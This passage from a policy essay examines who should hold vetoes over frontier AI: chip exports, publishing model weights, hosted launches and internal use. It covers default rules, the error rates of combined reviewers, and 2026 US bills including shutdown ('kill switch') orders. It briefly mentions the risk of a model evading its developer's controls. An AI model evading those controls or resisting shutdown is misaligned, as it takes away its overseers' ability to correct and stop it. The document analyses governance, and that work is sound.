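Reviews also take time, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that holding them in sequence causes more delay than holding them at once. Three 30-day reviews take 90 days in sequence but only 30 if held at once. Sah suggests that such delays probably do more harm the faster conditions change.

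### Five decisions and what silence should mean

A rule has to fit both how harmful each kind of mistake would be and how fast the technology changes. Suppose a frontier model stays near the front for four months and a generation of chips for a year. A 30-day review period would then take up a quarter of the model's time near the front, but only about 8% of the chips'.

| Decision | If the reviewer says nothing | Who should decide |
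|---|---|---|
| Chips for a rival state | No sale | Commerce for weaker chips; Congress for exceptions to a ban on the best ones |
| Chips for an ally | The sale goes ahead | Commerce, under general rules |
| Published weights | No publication above a danger threshold | Commerce, after an expert finding |
| Access through a company's servers | The launch goes ahead, unless experts have found serious danger | The developer, subject to a government power to stop it |
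| Internal use | Routine work continues; a few listed uses wait | The developer, with outside evaluators on site |

*Chips for a rival state* are the easiest case for refusing by default. Wrongly approving a sale gives the rival computing power that nobody can take back, which is worse than an American company losing a sale to a wrong refusal. Khawam quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calling China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI.

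Congress could review individual chip sales, because there are few large buyers and waiting a month does little harm. For the most advanced chips, a ban with exceptions only Congress can approve would give it real power. For less advanced chips, giving Congress 30 days to disapprove each sale would at least force disclosure.

With *chips for an ally*, delay is the greater risk. Khawam notes that complex licensing, even for close partners, could push them towards Chinese suppliers. There are also far more orders, and Congress would soon fall behind if it had to approve each one. Orders should go ahead unless Congress blocks them within a set period, perhaps 15 days, as for arms sales to allies. The most important conditions are limits on resale and on renting computing power to a rival's companies, which officials can check after delivery.

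*Published weights* justify the strictest rule, because nobody can recall them. Above a threshold of dangerous capability, release should require explicit approval, and it may be worth letting any one of several genuinely different reviewers veto it, even if they sometimes block a safe model. A month's delay matters less than it seems to, since people go on using open models long after better ones appear.

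Congress could set a deadline so that officials can't block a release by ignoring it, and let the developer ask a court to order a decision if they miss it. A missed deadline would not release the weights automatically. The reviewers should also compare the model with what people can already download, because blocking a release protects nobody if equally capable weights are public.

*Access through a company's servers* is mostly reversible, so the veto holder's silence can count as approval. A full 30-day wait for every launch would be expensive, but a staged release like that of GPT-5.6 lets some customers start during the review. The government then needs a way to stop a model after launch, such as a shutdown order, which works only for hosted models. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security issue such orders in certain emergencies,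 according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Even a hosted model can do damage before anyone withdraws it, since a cyberattack may take only hours. A serious adverse finding before launch should therefore change the default from allowing the launch to blocking it.

A fixed review period suits *internal use* least, because a company that changes its systems every week would have four or five 30-day reviews running at once. It would be better to require review only for particular new uses, such as first letting a model start training runs without a person approving each one. The company could wait for an official's decision on that use while continuing its ordinary work. Congress is badly placed to make these decisions because they involve trade secrets and often need an answer within days, but it can write the list of uses that require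 review.

The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs and Maloy are drafting with Representative Don Beyer, comes closest to this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, or four to five generations of models at the pace assumed here.

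### Combining the holders

The holders' strengths suggest a procedure like the one for Tarapur's uranium, in which experts make a finding first, the president can override it, and Congress votes only on overrides.

The order matters more than it might seem. Suppose the experts, the president and Congress each have the accuracy of the reviewers above, and their errors are independent:

| Design | Dangerous releases caught | Safe releases wrongly stopped |
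|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 70% | 10% |
| Experts, with a presidential override | 49% | 1% |
| The same, but Congress must approve each override | 63.7% | 1.9% |

If the president can override the experts without Congress's approval, a release stops only when the experts and the president both object, which happens for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of dangerous releases. If Congress must approve the override, a dangerous release that the experts reject goes ahead only when the president and Congress both make a mistake, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. This rule therefore stops 0.7 × 0.91 = 63.7% of dangerous releases. The share of safe releases wrongly blocked falls from 10% under the experts alone to 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.9%.

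A simple majority vote among the experts, the president and Congress would catch more, 78.4%, but Congress would have to consider every release. Under the override system, Congress would consider only about four of 40 releases a year, because the experts would stop about five and the president would try to override about four of those.

These figures overstate how well Congress would do, because its members would be better at judging the president's reasons than the test results. They also assume that Congress must *approve* an override. If Congress could only disapprove one, the president could veto the disapproval, and the design would usually work like the one in the middle row, but with more publicity. An approval rule would also need a fast-track procedure.

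Hamilton would have disliked the arrangement, because he thought a council attached to the executive was a "clog upon his good intentions" and a cloak for the executive's faults. The answer is to publish the finding, the override and the votes wherever secrecy allows, so that nobody can shift blame to the others.

The main bills of late 2026 combine experts with the executive. Hashim and colleagues compare three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth proposal in the table is a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers:

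| Proposal | Who tests | What lets the government block a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model misses federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | A finding of danger, with no binding federal safety standards |
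| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | An imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and that seems right for internal use. But the commerce secretary would make the decision, and the act's evaluators would work for the same government. The outside organisations in the other two bills would find it easier to contradict an administration in public, provided the developers don't choose and pay them.

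Anthropic's draft bill has the narrowest trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

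The word "imminent" suits an order to shut down a hosted model during an attack, but it is poorly suited to published weights, because someone might download a model today and take a year to misuse it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act used the same casualty and damage figures but defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which can cover slower harm (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

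*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, since the draft would override some state laws and limit the federal power to a short list of dangers. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. A deadline and an appeal would protect developers from arbitrary officials, as the short list does, without leaving out slow-moving risks.

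### Would a national veto move development abroad?

Critics of a national veto object that it binds only the country that adopts it. A developer that can't launch in the United States might move abroad, or a foreign rival might take its customers and then overtake it. The same dangerous model would still be released a little later, by a company that American officials can't inspect.

One reply is that frontier development cannot easily move without chips. Khawam reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. Washington also controls chip exports to third countries, so a company that moved to escape a model rule could still need an American licence for its hardware. This reply depends on strong chip controls. If the United States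 sells China the best chips, keeping a veto over its own models puts it at a greater disadvantage.

The law can also cover every model offered to American customers, wherever the company is based, so that a company gains little in that market by moving its headquarters. This approach works for hosted services, but not for weights that anyone can download or for models that a foreign company uses only internally.

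Supporters also argue that safety helps sales. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network said in a statement supporting Lieu and Moran's bill, published by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Banks and hospitals may well prefer a model that its developer can reliably shut down. The worry about delay remains, though, and how serious it is depends on what has to wait.

A 30-day review before public release sets a company back by about a month in the market, however many models it makes, because its engineers can work on the next model during the review. A 30-day wait before *internal* use can delay development further with each model. If each model takes four months to build and nobody can start its successor until the wait is over, six generations take 30 months instead of 24. Under the same assumptions, Amodei's speed limit of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.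 These delays are upper limits, because in practice engineers could do much of the work with older models.

The objection is therefore strongest against long waits before internal use, where an agreement with other countries would help most. It also weakens the case for a veto on publishing weights if a foreign developer is about to release an equally capable model. Blocking the American model would then delay public access to those capabilities only by the months until the foreign release, though defenders could still use that time to repair vulnerable software.
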